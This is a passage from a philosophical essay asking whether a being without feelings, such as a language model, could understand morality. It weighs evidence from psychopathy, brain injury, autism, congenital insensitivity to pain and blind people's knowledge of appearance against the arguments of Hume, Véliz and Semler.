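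Borrowing would matter more if it left the model unable to improve on its sources, but Hume's examples suggest that it doesn't always do so. He says that people praised giving money to beggars until they decided that it encouraged idleness, and admired the killing of tyrants until they learned from history that it made other rulers more suspicious and cruel. In both cases, new beliefs about consequences changed people's moral judgments, and a model could draw such conclusions from the historical record without feeling anything. It would have more difficulty where people knew the consequences and didn't care, as was true of many slave owners, because the record contains the owners' indifference as well as the anger of the enslaved and the abolitionists. A Humean could say that the general point of view favours the victims, since it requires sympathy with everyone the owners dealt with. A model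 could apply that standard too, but it would have borrowed the standard from the same human sources.

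## Evidence from psychopathy, brain injury and autism

If feelings cause moral judgments, as many sentimentalists hold, people whose feelings are much weaker than usual should judge differently. Most of the evidence comes from three groups. People with psychopathy feel little guilt or empathy, usually from childhood. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, have blunted guilt and compassion, but may have felt both normally for decades before the damage. Philosophers brought autistic people into the debate in the largely mistaken belief that they lacked empathy.

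Comparing these groups can show whether moral judgment survives when feeling is reduced, and whether the timing of the loss matters. Timing could matter because a woman who stops feeling guilt at fifty has already learned what is wrong with lying, while a child injured at one still has to learn it.

### Psychopathy and the moral/conventional task

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a test designed for children to ten psychopathic patients and ten other patients in English secure hospitals. The test describes misdeeds at school. Some have a victim, such as hitting another child, while others only break a convention, such as talking in class. The tester asks whether each act would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. According to *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013), children as young as three reliably answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong.

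The comparison patients drew this distinction, and the psychopathic patients mostly didn't. If the psychopathic patients had thought of morality as a set of arbitrary rules, they should have said that hitting was fine with permission. Instead they tended to say that nothing was fine, including talking. Blair argued that they wanted to seem reformed and took every rule very seriously because they couldn't tell which ones were different. The comparison patients presumably wanted to get out too but still drew the distinction, which supports his explanation. But someone who regards every rule as a moral one would give the same answers, and ten people is a very small group.

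In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove prisoners' incentive to condemn everything in order to make a good impression. They gave 109 prisoners, who varied in how psychopathic they were, a list of misdeeds. They explained that people considered exactly half of these wrong even without a rule against them, and asked which half. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse than the others, although those who scored high on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse. By Levy's account, intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in performance.

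Levy objects that the new instructions changed the question. Blair asked patients what they thought was wrong, while the later study asked prisoners to predict what most people think is wrong. An anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without condemning any of them. Knowing that something is wrong requires believing that it is. Levy predicts that psychopathic people would deny that some moral rules bind them if they were asked in the right way and had nothing to gain.

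Some evidence supports separating the two questions. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes a study in which some people said whether they personally found an act acceptable and others said whether society would. If psychopathy affected only the grasp of society's standards, it should have been related to both sets of answers in the same way. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves.

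Sorting acts into two categories is also a small part of moral understanding as Hills describes it, because it doesn't require giving reasons. Blair did ask for reasons, and the psychopathic patients mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the others.

A deeper problem with the task is that it treats moral rules as serious, concerned with victims, and impossible for any authority to waive. A rule often has some of these features without the others. Levy points out that pinching someone hurts but is probably less wrong than parking across the entrance to a motorway at rush hour, and that boxers waive their right not to be punched. A person could therefore do badly on the task and still understand a good deal about morality.

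### Larger samples and small differences

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. They left out the moral/conventional task and included two other kinds of test. One uses sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a bridge to stop a train that will kill five people. The other follows the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and scores the reasons people give, ranking self-interest lowest and general principles highest.

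The overall correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so differences in psychopathy account for about 2 per cent of the differences in judgment. The correlation was 0.16 for dilemmas and 0.10 for reasoning, though the result for reasoning wasn't statistically significant. It was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so even 0.14 may be too high.

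This is weaker evidence than it looks that people can judge normally with very little guilt or empathy, because fewer than one in ten participants came from prisons or psychiatric settings. Most were students or members of the public who filled in a questionnaire, and few would count as psychopaths. Marshall and colleagues found no significant difference between types of sample, though they had too few prison studies to rule one out. Two studies that gave dilemmas to male offenders found correlations of 0.02 among 32 men and 0.33 among 48.

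The scoring of the dilemmas is also questionable. Marshall and colleagues counted a willingness to kill one person to save several as a sign of moral deficit, but many moral philosophers think this is the right choice. Someone might make it because he cares about the people he would save, or because he doesn't much mind killing. Newer studies separate these motives by varying whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act, and whether its benefits outweigh its harms. A paper excerpted by Ethical Psychology (2022) used this method and found substantial differences in people with elevated psychopathic traits, particularly in how far they followed moral norms. It disputes a 2020 review by Larsen and colleagues, which found no consistent evidence of any deficit in moral judgment.

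Psychopathic traits seem to affect how much people care about harming others more than whether they judge harmful acts acceptable. When Marshall and colleagues pooled questionnaires about which considerations people find morally relevant, psychopathy was associated with less concern about harm (a correlation of −0.26) but hardly any less about loyalty (−0.07). In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, 102 students answered ten dilemmas, and those with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do the harmful thing but no more likely to say it was acceptable.

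*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* comes closest to showing how a missing feeling could change a moral judgment. About 40 adults judged whether it was acceptable to say various things, some of them frightening, to other people. Psychopathic traits were more closely related to judgments about causing fear than to judgments about physical harm. People with more of these traits expected to feel less fear if someone said the frightening things to them (a correlation of −0.38), and this statistically explained part of the link between psychopathy and finding threats acceptable. The explanation is plausible, since someone who wouldn't be frightened by a threat may not see why it matters to anyone else. But the statistical evidence for it only just passed the usual threshold, and the sample was very small.

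### Adults who lose their social emotions

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six people whose ventromedial prefrontal cortex was damaged in adulthood by a burst blood vessel or tumour surgery. A psychologist rated their loss of empathy, embarrassment and guilt as severe in five cases and milder in the sixth. Their general intelligence was mostly unaffected. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 people with injuries elsewhere in the brain.

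Everyone answered 50 questions about what they would do. Eleven were moral dilemmas that involved no direct violence, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and towards one. The patients answered these like everyone else. Another 21 involved harming someone more directly, and the patients' odds of saying yes to these were about three times those of either comparison group.

The whole difference came from 13 hard cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, where the patients' odds of saying yes were about five times as high. Every patient said no to the other eight, which were easy cases such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it.

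Healthy volunteers had rated the proposed acts in the easy and hard cases as equally emotional. The patients therefore rejected some very upsetting acts without the usual emotional response. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that they relied on rules they still knew. The rules agree in an easy case, but in a hard case a rule against harming people conflicts with a rule about saving as many as possible. The patients lacked the emotional reaction that would normally count against smothering the baby.

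Measurements of sweating, which increases slightly when people are emotionally aroused, support this. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that healthy people who sweat more when considering such dilemmas are less willing to endorse the harm, and that patients with this injury don't show this response before endorsing it. Findings like these helped lead Antonio Damasio, a researcher on the 2007 study, to propose that bodily reactions guide decisions.

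A utilitarian might say that the injury improved the patients' judgment in the hard cases, but it would be difficult to say the same about their judgments of intent. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) describes nine patients, also injured as adults, who judged failed attempts to harm people, including attempted murder, more leniently than other people did. Suppose a nurse tries to poison a patient, but the powder turns out to be sugar. Most people think she has done something terrible because of what she meant to do. These patients gave intent too little weight, so their injuries had affected more than their answers to far-fetched dilemmas.

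Weak emotion may not be the cause of this leniency. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of such injuries, suggests that these patients have trouble thinking about anything they are not currently perceiving, including the future and other people's intentions. A person with that problem would judge the poisoner leniently no matter how strongly they felt about poisoning.

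### Children who never had them

Injuries in infancy seem to do much more damage. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults. A vehicle had run over one at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a brain tumour from the other at three months. Both seemed to recover well, and they grew up in stable homes with educated parents. But both lied often, stole, sometimes attacked people, and showed no guilt. Their brothers and sisters had no such problems.

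Both had normal intelligence, but when given Kohlberg's dilemmas they reasoned mostly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do, and they often failed to identify the main issue in a social dilemma. The same researchers had studied more than 25 people injured as adults, who could generally still state social rules and solve social problems on paper. Those patients often managed their own lives badly, but they didn't usually steal or become violent.

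Even two striking cases can't establish much. In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues used simple moral scenarios to compare early and late brain injuries more directly, again in a small group of patients. People injured during childhood were more likely than others to approve of breaking a moral rule or hurting someone for their own benefit. People injured as adults rejected these acts as firmly as healthy people did.

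The researchers also tested people with psychopathy, who gave selfish answers like those of the patients injured early. But according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*, the typical psychopath doesn't have this kind of brain damage, so similar answers may have different causes.

### Whether feeling is needed only for learning

One possible conclusion is that people need emotion to acquire moral understanding but can keep most of that understanding if they later lose the emotion. Similarly, Beethoven went on composing after he lost his hearing, but he probably wouldn't have become a composer if he had been born deaf. The conclusion would also fit Aristotle's view that the training of feelings comes before explanation.

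However, the children in Anderson's study had lost more than guilt and empathy. By the age of three, the girl barely responded to punishment. As adults, both patients played a card game in which some decks paid well at first but lost money in the long run, and they never learned to avoid those decks. They had a general problem with learning from consequences, which could explain why years of correction did so little, even if guilt has no special role in moral learning.

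*Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation*, which describes a patient known as B.W., suggests that distant parts of the brain may need signals from this region to develop normally. If so, an injury at three months could leave a person with a differently organised brain, and comparing that person with patients injured as adults would not isolate the effect of emotion. The paper also offers another explanation for the difference between early and late injuries, which is that people injured late can compensate by drawing on experience they gained beforehand.

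Psychopathy makes it harder to defend the conclusion that children need guilt and empathy to learn morality. Psychopathic people have usually felt little of either since childhood, so if the conclusion is right, they should judge about as badly in adulthood as people with brain injuries from infancy. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found that they do, but the correlation of 0.14 suggests that their judgment is mostly better than that. The results may differ because of the questions used. The standard dilemmas rarely reveal whether someone approves of hurting others for his own benefit. For example, pushing a man off a bridge to save five strangers does nothing for the person who pushes him. Until researchers put selfish scenarios to large samples of offenders, nobody can be confident about how much of ordinary moral judgment psychopathic people acquire.

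It is also unclear whether the adult patients kept a store of verdicts, like the program that looks up falling times in a table, or the ability to work out verdicts from reasons. A store would be enough for the eight easy cases, since most adults have heard that people shouldn't abandon babies. The patients did worse on failed poisonings, which are less routine. Even so, people who feel very little guilt or compassion can still tell right from wrong across a wide range of cases, which counts against the idea that every moral judgment requires feeling guilt or compassion at the time.

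### Autism and concern for reasons

The philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued in 2002 that moral agency doesn't depend on empathy. She accepted the then-standard view that psychopathic and autistic people both lack empathy. If Hume was right to base moral concern on sympathy, neither group should have moral concern. But many autistic people care a great deal about doing right. They work out rules of conduct with great effort, and are distressed to learn that they have hurt someone. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs a concern to act on reasons, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's. Psychopathic people seem to lack this concern even when their own interests are at stake, since they often wreck their own plans on impulse.

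Blair's work fits her argument. In 1996 he gave autistic children the test about misdeeds at school. They could tell moral rules from conventional ones, including children who had trouble working out what another person believed.

Victoria McGeer replied in 2008 that a concern for reasons may be a feeling too. Some autistic people have a strong need for order and are upset when things are not as they should be. If this need moves them to act well, they show that morality can grow from a different emotion, not that it can exist without emotion.

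Elisa Aaltola replied in 2014 that Kennett had conflated cognitive and affective empathy. As Semler summarises her argument, psychopathic people are good at working out what others feel but share little of it, while autistic people have the reverse pattern. Aaltola agreed with Kennett that autistic people are moral agents and psychopathic people are not, so she inferred that moral agency requires affective empathy, which involves felt experience.

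Semler questions whether psychopathic people lack moral agency, since they may fully understand morality but ignore it. Even if they aren't moral agents, the cause might be poor rational self-control rather than a lack of shared feeling. This criticism seems fair, because psychopathic people differ from other people in many ways besides empathy, and comparing the two groups can't show which difference matters.

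Later research has undermined Kennett's premise. In 2008 Isabel Dziobek and colleagues showed emotional photographs to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, now part of the autism diagnosis, and 18 other adults. The autistic participants were worse at identifying what the people in the pictures felt, but showed just as much emotional concern for them. Some autistic people do respond less to others' feelings, and this seems to result largely from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying one's own emotions. A 2019 meta-analysis by Emily Kinnaird and colleagues found alexithymia in about 50 per cent of autistic people and 5 per cent of others. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received a painful shock, and found that the strength of the brain response depended on alexithymia, not on autism.

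Autistic and non-autistic people also have difficulty understanding each other. The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that non-autistic people are often just as poor at understanding autistic people, and nobody concludes from this that non-autistic people lack empathy.

So autistic people as a group are not an example of morality without empathy. Aaltola's description fits the evidence better, but it leaves out the many autistic people who have alexithymia, or trouble identifying their own emotions. They are a better test of Kennett's idea. In 2015 Rebecca Brewer and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people, matched for alexithymia, whether it was acceptable to say things that would provoke emotions in others. Among the non-autistic people, alexithymia predicted their judgments. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* reported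 a similar link, with alexithymic people more willing to sacrifice one person for several. Among the autistic people in Brewer's study, alexithymia made no difference, and autism itself didn't predict judgments either. They seem to have reached similar conclusions without relying on their emotional reactions, perhaps by applying rules.

Weak cognitive empathy can also impair moral judgment. Joseph Moran and colleagues found in 2011 that 13 autistic adults judged accidental harm more harshly than 13 non-autistic adults did, apparently because they gave less weight to the person's innocent belief. If a nurse gives a man the wrong drug because someone else mislabelled the bottle, people need to work out what she believed to judge her fairly, and they can't learn that by sharing her distress.

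### From patients to machines

All of these people had feelings. The patients injured as adults had mostly normal moods and could lose their temper when provoked. Psychopathic prisoners get bored and angry, and people born unable to feel pain still feel other things. A severe loss of guilt is very different from having no felt experience, and no clinical case comes close to having none. A sentimentalist can always say that a patient's remaining feelings were enough for moral understanding.

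The people in these studies also all had a human upbringing. The patients who judged well after a late injury had already lived ordinary moral lives for decades, so their cases can't show that a being that never felt guilt could learn to judge equally well. A language model may be able to learn from other people's moral experience through text, but every patient who kept good judgment had his own experience to draw on, so these cases don't show that learning from other people's experience works.

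The failures are also hard to apply to AI. The children injured in infancy may have learned so little because punishment and disapproval barely affected them. A language model wouldn't have that problem, because a low score in training changes it whether or not it feels anything. The injuries may also have disrupted planning, learning and the growth of other brain regions, and a system without feelings could have working equivalents of all of these.

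Levy's objection to the prison study applies better to AI because it doesn't depend on how brains work. A prisoner who had learned how other people use the word "wrong" could sort the list correctly without thinking that anything on it was wrong. Researchers can ask him what he himself thinks and make sure he has nothing to gain from lying. But a language model learned to talk about both its own views and other people's from the same human writing, so its answer is weaker evidence than his.

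## Whether one must have felt pain to understand harm

Hume's theory of ideas gives a reason to think that a being without feelings could never learn what harm is from other people's writing. In section 2 of *An Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he argues that every simple idea is a faint copy of an earlier impression, his word for a vivid perception such as a sight, a pain or a burst of anger. People can combine and enlarge their ideas, so anyone who has seen gold and a mountain can think of a golden mountain. But they can't create the simple ideas they start from, so a man blind from birth has no notion of colours. Likewise, Hume says, a man of mild manners can form no idea of settled revenge or cruelty, and a selfish person can't easily conceive of great friendship.

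Hume uses the principle as a test. When a philosopher seems to be using a word without meaning, Hume asks which impression the supposed idea came from. A being that had never felt anything would fail this test for "pain", "grief" and "cruelty", however well it used the words.

The remark about the mild man is odd, though. A nurse who has never wanted to torment a patient can still condemn a colleague who does, because her own injuries have taught her what cruelty does to its victims. Hume's own rules also let people imagine more than the remark allows. He thinks people form the idea of God by taking the goodness and wisdom they find in themselves and increasing them without limit, so a mild man who has once felt resentful could presumably imagine a much stronger resentment in the same way. Hume even admits an exception to the principle. Someone who had seen every shade of blue but one could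 probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. He thought the case too unusual to matter, but much of the later debate is about how far people can use feelings they have had to understand feelings they haven't.

### Mary and the first pain

Frank Jackson's Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, is like Hume's blind man except that she knows all the physical facts about colour vision. When Jackson introduced her in 1982, he thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw a ripe tomato. He concluded that some facts are not physical, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is therefore false.

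Most critics accept that something changes for Mary but reject Jackson's conclusion. One objection, found in *Can Neuroscientists Test a New Physicalist Mind/Body View*, is that he simply assumes that knowing what an experience is like isn't a kind of physical knowledge. Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that Mary learns no new fact but gains abilities, such as recognising red by sight and imagining it. Jackson later gave up the argument. What Mary gained matters more for moral understanding than whether physicalism is true, because an ability may have substitutes. For example, the right instrument would have let her pick out red tomatoes before she had seen red.

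Kahane (2010) tells a similar story about value in *Feeling pain for the very first time*. He argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains new normative knowledge, meaning knowledge of what is good or bad or of what she has reason to do. She may have read that pain is bad, but now she seems to find it out. Kahane is arguing against internalism, roughly the theory that people's reasons all depend on what they already want, which he thinks can't explain what she learns. He isn't writing about machines.

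Kahane's example also suggests one reason testimony about pain might not be enough. Before her first pain, his character is like the person in Hills's account who knows only from testimony that an act is wrong. She can say that she shouldn't press on a patient's wound because it would hurt him, and that being hurt is bad because it feels awful, but she has never felt what she is describing.

It isn't clear how much this matters, since people who have felt pain can't say much more about why it is bad than she can. By Hills's list, it matters only if it stops her from doing something, most likely judging new cases. She might not be able to tell how bad an unfamiliar injury is, or whether an hour of nausea is worse than a minute of sharp pain.

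What she learns may also have little to do with the sensation. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition that usually follows brain damage, say that they feel pain but don't mind it, and some smile when a doctor pricks them. If one of them felt pain for the first time, they probably wouldn't learn that it was bad. People seem to learn that pain is bad by minding it, and they mind many things besides injuries.

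### Véliz's moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks that a being without feelings can't be a moral agent at all. The main argument of Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, comes to this:

1. Beings that feel nothing can't value anything.
2. Beings that value nothing can't act for moral reasons.
3. Moral agents must be able to act for moral reasons.
4. So beings that feel nothing aren't moral agents.

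She uses "feeling" to mean at least the capacity to experience pleasure and pain. She also argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt it.

Véliz imagines a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping. She argues that the person's aching arms don't give the robot a reason to help, because it wants nothing, doesn't know what aching arms feel like, and is only following an instruction. She also imagines a woman asking a zombie to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps off, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. Its values, if we can call them that, would only be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

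Suppose the woman had told the zombie that it was standing on her train ticket. If it could step off for that reason, it can respond to reasons, except those about feelings. If it couldn't, the problem must be that it doesn't care about anything, rather than its ignorance of pain. Véliz seems to think it couldn't, so her argument depends mostly on the first premise, that caring requires feeling. That premise needs its own defence, since on the popular account of desire that Semler cites, a desire needn't involve any feeling.

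Some of Véliz's support for it is also out of date. She writes that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, only programme it. This was a fair description of the software that screened job applicants in 2021. Language models now often change their answers when users give them reasons, so she would have to argue that this isn't persuasion.

Véliz concedes that people don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still feel for a woman in labour and want to help her. Some sense of what pleasure and pain are like is enough. Véliz describes feeling as the basis of an internal laboratory in which people try out their actions. They imagine injuring someone, remember what pain is like, and flinch.

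The concession is sensible, because without it hardly anyone would understand anyone else. But in making it Véliz accepts, like Hume with his missing shade of blue, that people can work out feelings they haven't had from those they have. She then has to explain why the step from no feeling to a little feeling matters so much more than all the steps after it.

### What a minimum of feeling would add

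Semler develops her reply in her article and in her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), which Véliz and Hills supervised. She begins with how people think about other people's pain. When a colleague burns her hand, you don't feel the burn, so you must be using what Semler calls a third-person concept of pain. A being with only this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do, but not what pain feels like. Semler thinks what it does know would be enough for it to work out its obligations, and she adds that nobody possesses any concept completely.

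Véliz could reply that the third-person concept depends on the first-person one. To think that your colleague is in pain may just be to think that she has what you had when you burned yourself. Semler offers several examples in which people's own experience doesn't seem to be doing the work:

- A woman who has been sad now and then tells someone with depression that she understands. The depressed person may reasonably object, because ordinary sadness is a poor guide to depression.
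- Someone who has never been a refugee can still understand that being one is morally significant and ought to affect people's decisions.
- Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, but people can understand that it is wrong to make one suffer, and why.

The example of depression shows that experience can mislead people, but not that a listener who had never been sad would do better. The refugee example is also weaker than it looks, because everyone who thinks about refugees has been afraid, and most people have missed home.

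The octopus is the best of the three examples because human experience helps so little with it. We can't even read an octopus's face. In 2021 the biologist Robyn Crook found that octopuses injected with dilute acid afterwards avoided the chamber where she had injected them, and came to prefer one where she had given them a local anaesthetic. She didn't need to consult her own experience of pain to run the experiment. Véliz could still say that the experiment showed only whether octopuses feel pain, and that Crook knew such a bad thing existed because she had felt it herself. All three examples are therefore compatible with the view that understanding harm requires some minimum of feeling.

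Semler accepts this, which is why she asks what the minimum contributes. Answering her convincingly means naming a question that a being without the minimum would get wrong, and the nurse's lie shows how hard that is. A false yes would make the dying man feel better. The wrong doesn't consist in pain, so the nurse's memory of toothache won't help her see it. If any experience helps, it is probably that of having something matter to her, such as wanting to settle a quarrel before it was too late. Véliz could say that this is the minimum, and it seems a better candidate than pain. But she would then be repeating her first premise, that nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing, and Semler had asked for a reason to accept it.

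So the burden of proof still falls mainly on Véliz, who says that moral understanding is impossible without feeling. But Semler hasn't shown that it is possible, since everyone in her examples feels something. She also admits that her claim is partly speculative.

The claim that a particular AI system understands morality needs much more evidence than either of them offers, and Semler doesn't make it. In her thesis, submitted in January 2025, she argues that the AI systems of the time lacked both mental states and moral understanding. She thinks their lack of feeling is the wrong reason to deny that they understand morality.

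### People who have never felt pain

A few people have never felt physical pain, because of inherited defects in the nerve fibres that normally carry it. Studying them can show how much the experience of physical pain adds to judgments about it. It can't settle whether a being with no feelings at all could understand harm, since these people feel grief and embarrassment like anyone else.

In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested 12 people born insensitive to pain. *Misery and Empathy* (Neurocritic, 2006) reports that none of them winced or pulled away from long pinpricks, hard pressure or heat of 50°C. The researchers used three tasks to compare them with people who feel pain normally.

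In the first task, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much various events would hurt someone, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. The patients' ratings of other people's pain didn't differ from the comparison group's. In the second task, participants judged pain from people's facial expressions, and the two groups again gave very similar answers.

The third task used video clips of accidents, including a skateboarder landing on his back and a woman falling on a treadmill. The researchers chose clips in which nobody cried out or showed pain on their face. The patients' ratings were significantly lower than the comparison group's and varied more from one patient to another. The patients also found the clips less upsetting.

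The variation depended on empathy, which the researchers measured with a questionnaire. Danziger (2013) reports in *Empathie et douleur* that patients with low scores greatly underestimated the pain in such scenes, while those with high scores judged it correctly. Among people who could feel pain, empathy scores did not affect their ratings.

The patients had presumably learned from other people how much a dentist's drill hurts. That knowledge helped less when they judged an unfamiliar accident without hearing a scream. But the more empathetic patients still worked out how painful it was, so having felt pain wasn't necessary even in these cases. The evidence is limited because there were only 12 patients. They may also have rated falls as less painful because they had often walked away from falls themselves, rather than because they lacked some concept.

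In 2009 Danziger and colleagues scanned the brains of 13 patients who cannot feel pain and 13 other people while they watched body parts being injured and faces in pain. Two regions that researchers associate with pain became active in both groups. Jarrett (2009), in *The empathic powers of those who can’t feel pain*, describes a popular theory that people understand someone else's pain by simulating it in their own pain circuits. If this were right, the patients should have responded differently from the other group.

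This doesn't show that the patients shared the pain they saw. Tim Salomons and colleagues later applied painful stimuli to the hands of six people, two of whom couldn't feel pain. Health Imaging reports that the brain regions commonly active during pain responded normally in those two, so activity there isn't a reliable sign of pain.

Among the patients, those with higher empathy scores had more activity in brain regions involved in taking another person's perspective. The other participants did not show this pattern. "It's far from automatic," Danziger told Science News. He and his colleagues suggest that the patients may draw on emotional pain they have felt, such as grief or exclusion. If so, their case fits Véliz's concession that people can use what they have felt to understand what they haven't.

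Véliz also notes that psychopathic people who tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that insensitivity to pain may contribute to insensitivity to other people's suffering. Danziger's 2006 study fits less well with this suggestion, because its patients felt no physical pain and their empathy scores didn't differ from anyone else's.

Having felt pain also doesn't make people good at judging it in others. Danziger cites a study in which emergency patients rated their pain at 7.7 out of 10 on average, while the nurses who assessed them rated it at 4.2. In another, physiotherapists who regularly treated chronic pain underestimated the pain in patients' faces, although relatives of such patients judged it better than most people. In an Israeli study, Jewish doctors and midwives underestimated the labour pains of Bedouin women compared with those of Jewish women, though both groups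 of women had reported similar pain. All these professionals had presumably felt pain themselves, so more experience of pain doesn't look like the remedy.

### What blind people know about appearance

Hume's claim about the blind man has been better tested than his claim about the mild man. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. Participants ordered animals by size and height, and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups agreed substantially, though not perfectly, on everything except colour. For example, both ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that only the sighted participants thought bears were larger than cows.

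Kim and colleagues think that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what else they know about it, such as what kind of animal it is and where it lives. If blind people were mainly remembering what sighted people had told them, the two groups should have agreed most about colour, because it is the easiest of these properties to put into words, but they disagreed about it most.

Bedny also worked with Hauptman, Keil and others on a 2025 paper, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, which tested this kind of inference with colour. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a fairy-tale book to have more colours than an instruction manual. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are usually for children, and that colours catch a child's attention.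 On average, a blind person's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a separate sighted group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted person's. A version of GPT-4 trained only on text scored a little lower than the blind participants, at about 0.5.

Hume could insist that the blind participants still had no idea of colour, because by "idea" he means something like a faint image. If so, they could reason well about colour without having an idea of it. They used an explanation to reach a conclusion about a case that nobody had described to them, which is what Hills asks of someone who understands. A being that had never felt pain might likewise infer from an injury's effects on the body, and from how people behave afterwards, that the injury hurts.

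The results for animals are a reason for caution, though. Blind people can learn a good deal about size and shape by touch, but their knowledge differed most from sighted people's on colour, which has no equivalent in the other senses. A being with no feelings would likewise have no equivalent for pain, whereas Danziger's patients could at least draw on grief.

### How bad a harm is and what it is like

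The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences teach people things they couldn't have learned otherwise, and also change what they want. Her main example is having a first child. She thinks people can't make this choice rationally by imagining what parenthood would be like, because they can't know beforehand. Dying is probably another such experience, and nobody the nurse could ask has been through it.

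But Paul allows that people don't have to be eaten by a shark to know that it would be terrible. The nurse can likewise know that dying without hearing from your son is a serious loss, even if she can't know what it is like. Conversely, a man whose father beat him knows exactly what it was like, but he may insist that it never did him any harm and be quite wrong about how bad it was.

Imagination can be a poor way of judging how serious something is. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54 per cent of the people with serious disabilities in their study rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Many people without disabilities assume that such a life must be miserable, even though they have plenty of feelings to draw on when they imagine it. They would judge it more accurately by asking people who have serious disabilities.

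Lidal Dror makes a related argument about oppression in *Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?* (2023). Oppressed people usually know more than others about how their oppression works. Dror thinks this is because they encounter it more often and have more reason to pay attention, not because outsiders are unable in principle to learn the same things. An outsider may never know exactly how an insult feels to its target, but in Dror's view what matters is that it hurt, and perhaps how much.

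This is a good answer to the idea that only victims can understand a wrong, though Sliwa's example of stalking shows that outsiders may have to wait a long time before victims can explain the wrong to them.

Judging how much something hurts is harder than knowing that it hurts. Danziger's less empathetic patients knew that falling off a skateboard hurts, but underestimated the pain. Someone who made that mistake on a ward would give patients too little pain relief, even while understanding why pain relief matters. A being with no feelings would have to rely on reports and measurements to judge how bad anything was. That may be enough if patients can describe their pain and people believe them. The emergency nurses would have done better to take patients at their word than to rely on their own judgment.

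Some patients can't describe their pain. Danziger notes that doctors long regarded newborns' cries as automatic reactions, and used this to justify operating without anaesthetic. In 1985 surgeons in Washington operated on Jill Lawson's premature son after giving him a drug that paralysed him but didn't relieve pain. When she found out, she campaigned against the practice, without needing a trial to show her it was harmful. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during surgery had smaller stress reactions and fewer complications, which helped change what doctors did. Their trial relied on hormone levels and medical records, which a researcher could have analysed without ever having felt pain.

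## What a living body could contribute

A robot with cameras and arms has a body but might feel nothing, so the case for needing a body is separate from the case for needing pain. People who think moral understanding requires a body usually argue that words get their meaning from sensing and moving, that signals from the body steer people's choices, or that only a being that can be harmed or die can care about anything. A camera and wheels might be enough for a robot's words to have meaning, but caring seems to need a body more like an animal's.

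### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He compared a computer that handles only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. His solution was to connect some basic words to the world through the senses and build the others from them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn to recognise a zebra by being told that it is a striped horse.

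This is close to Hume's golden mountain, but Harnad's solution requires only a system that can sort things by their effects on its sensors, whether or not it feels anything. The solution is also harder to apply to morality, because nobody can point at wrongness as they can at a horse. Perhaps "lie" is built from "say", "believe" and "false", and these eventually from things people see and do. But a learner may not have to start with seeing and doing. Unlike a dictionary, a library records what people said about things they had seen, so the patterns in its text carry information about those things.

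In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information models pick up by comparing people's ratings of about 4,442 words with those of four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also trained on images. The questions included how exciting a word is and how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

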